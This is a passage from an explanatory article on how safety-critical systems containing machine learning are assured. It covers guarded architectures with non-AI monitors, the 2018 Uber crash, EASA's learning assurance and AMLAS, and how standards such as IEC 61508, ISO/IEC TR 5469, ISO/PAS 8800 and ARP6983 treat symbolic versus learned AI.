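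This argument is strong for pedestrian detectors but weaker for small networks with precise specifications. Developers need a reason to believe that a property holds in all circumstances. They usually get that reason from understanding the component, but they can also get it from a verifier without anyone understanding the weights, as happened for some properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say only that such verification is infeasible for most AI components.

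They recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers do understand. In their terms, a system is *assuredly guarded* if its monitor uses no AI. For example, a drone may have to stay inside a fixed region of airspace, and conventional navigation can check and enforce that limit. Sometimes engineers can change the task to make such a monitor possible. A self-driving shuttle bus with its own track, for instance, doesn't need to recognise other traffic.

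A self-driving car in ordinary traffic is usually *unassuredly guarded*, because its monitor also depends on learned perception. A simple emergency brake would avoid that dependence, but it would address only some hazards. One US study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, which included crashes other than forward collisions.

The Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows why a monitor's inputs matter. A test car hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem. Ladkin (2024) adds in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the car's built-in Volvo braking system was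 switched off in favour of Uber's own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying the nuclear industry's layers of protection. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if conditions move towards the edge of the safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, the first two layers could both use machine learning, with conventional emergency braking as the last. Nobody could give the middle layer a strong guarantee, but it would still make harsh emergency stops rarer. The top safety claim would then depend on the brakes, which can't prevent every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will also need some trust in their learned parts.

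### Assuring the data and the training

Another approach is to try to justify that trust by checking how developers made the network. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as saying that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process. In EASA's view, the hardest part was guaranteeing that a network trained on samples would perform well on data outside those samples.

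EASA calls its approach *learning assurance*. Its definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, covers all the planned steps developers take to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, describes a W-shaped process that adds steps for managing the data, training the network and independently checking both.

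For the runway detector, the developers would first define the conditions under which it may operate, for example particular runways in daylight with at least 5 km of visibility. They would collect pictures covering all of those conditions, check the labels, and keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data, and evidence that the copy on the aircraft behaves like the one the developers tested.

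The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) organises similar work around a safety case. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. In each stage, developers produce evidence and the part of the argument that uses it. They derive the requirements from the hazards of the whole system. In the runway example, the developers would have to explain why an error of 4 m on 99% of approaches is acceptable, and their answer would depend on the monitor.

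Learning assurance helps developers answer questions about what their data covered. If a reviewer asks whether the tests included wet runways, the developers can point to the data requirements and count the pictures. Learning assurance is less useful for supporting claims of extreme reliability, because a careful process should make faults rarer, but nobody knows by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby consider careful data collection good practice but not yet an adequate basis for assured perception.

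The regulators' limits suggest they partly agree. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if the developers trained them in advance on labelled examples. It also won't relax its demands on a network just because the network is part of a larger system. The runway developers would therefore need to show that the monitor prevents the network's errors from causing a hazardous or catastrophic failure.

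### Do the standards separate symbolic from learned systems?

Several organisations are writing rules for AI in safety-related systems, and many of the documents are still drafts or guidance:

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety-related electronics in general | Second edition published in 2010 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety-related systems in general | Published in January 2024 as guidance, with no binding requirements |
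| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Draft, with publication originally planned for June 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025, with comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | AI in aviation, including more autonomous systems | Draft guidance published in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |

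IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. It lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. This entry covers only one use of AI, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on neural networks. The standard's description of the technique mentions rules derived from a specification, so the entry was evidently written with rule-based programs in mind and was not a judgement that rules are safe and learning is dangerous.

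ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes closest to addressing whether existing methods can show the required properties. Class I covers AI technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify the required properties and other methods to establish them. Class III covers technology for which developers can't identify such properties and methods. The report separately grades how the system uses AI, from making safety decisions during operation to having no effect on safety. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

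A small network with a precise specification could therefore belong to a different class from a large image classifier. But Ladkin argues that the report takes too narrow a view of AI by describing it as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter, a neural network was part of the flight controller and helped the pilot control a damaged aircraft. The network issued commands to the aircraft rather than answers to questions, so Ladkin concludes that the report's description doesn't fit it.

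ISO/PAS 8800 mostly deals with machine learning. It extends car-safety standards on faulty electronics and on functions that work as designed but can't handle road conditions safely. Developers have to argue that the AI component's errors don't create an unreasonable risk in the vehicle, so they can't establish safety just by choosing a symbolic method.

The draft of ARP6983 / ED-324 follows the simple reading more closely. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts conventional "knowledge-based" engineering with "data-based" engineering. The draft applies only to machine learning and covers networks trained in advance on labelled examples, up to level C. The stated reasons for treating machine learning separately are that people can't directly understand a learned design or trace it to functional needs. These are good reasons for new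 guidance, but the draft groups a network that imitates a trusted table with one that recognises runways, although the first has a far better specification. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

EASA's early guidance was mostly about machine learning, but Proposed Issue 03 also covers symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft proposes a separate kind of assurance for systems that reason from logic and stored knowledge. An ordinary program whose hand-written rules are fully traceable does not count as such a system. But if a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from a knowledge base, the developers need to show that the knowledge is correct and sufficiently complete.

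These proposals are not yet final rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that by September 2026, EASA had not published its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07, and that a second proposal had yet to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

Experts disagree about how much easier symbolic systems are to assure. Ladkin writes that standard methods can mostly verify symbolic AI software but not software based on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby reply, in effect, that a sound reasoning program can still reach false conclusions from bad premises, and that individually sensible rules can conflict. They think modern symbolic AI has much the same problem, and that combining it with machine learning doesn't remove it. Both can be right, because checking the program that applies the rules is easier than checking that the rules are true.

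If the hospital's system were subject to EASA's draft, the program that compares a dose with the ceiling would probably count as ordinary software. If an interpreter combined the three hundred dosing rules to reach conclusions that nobody had written down, the rules might need the new kind of assurance and its extra evidence, as the neural network would, even though a pharmacist had read every rule.
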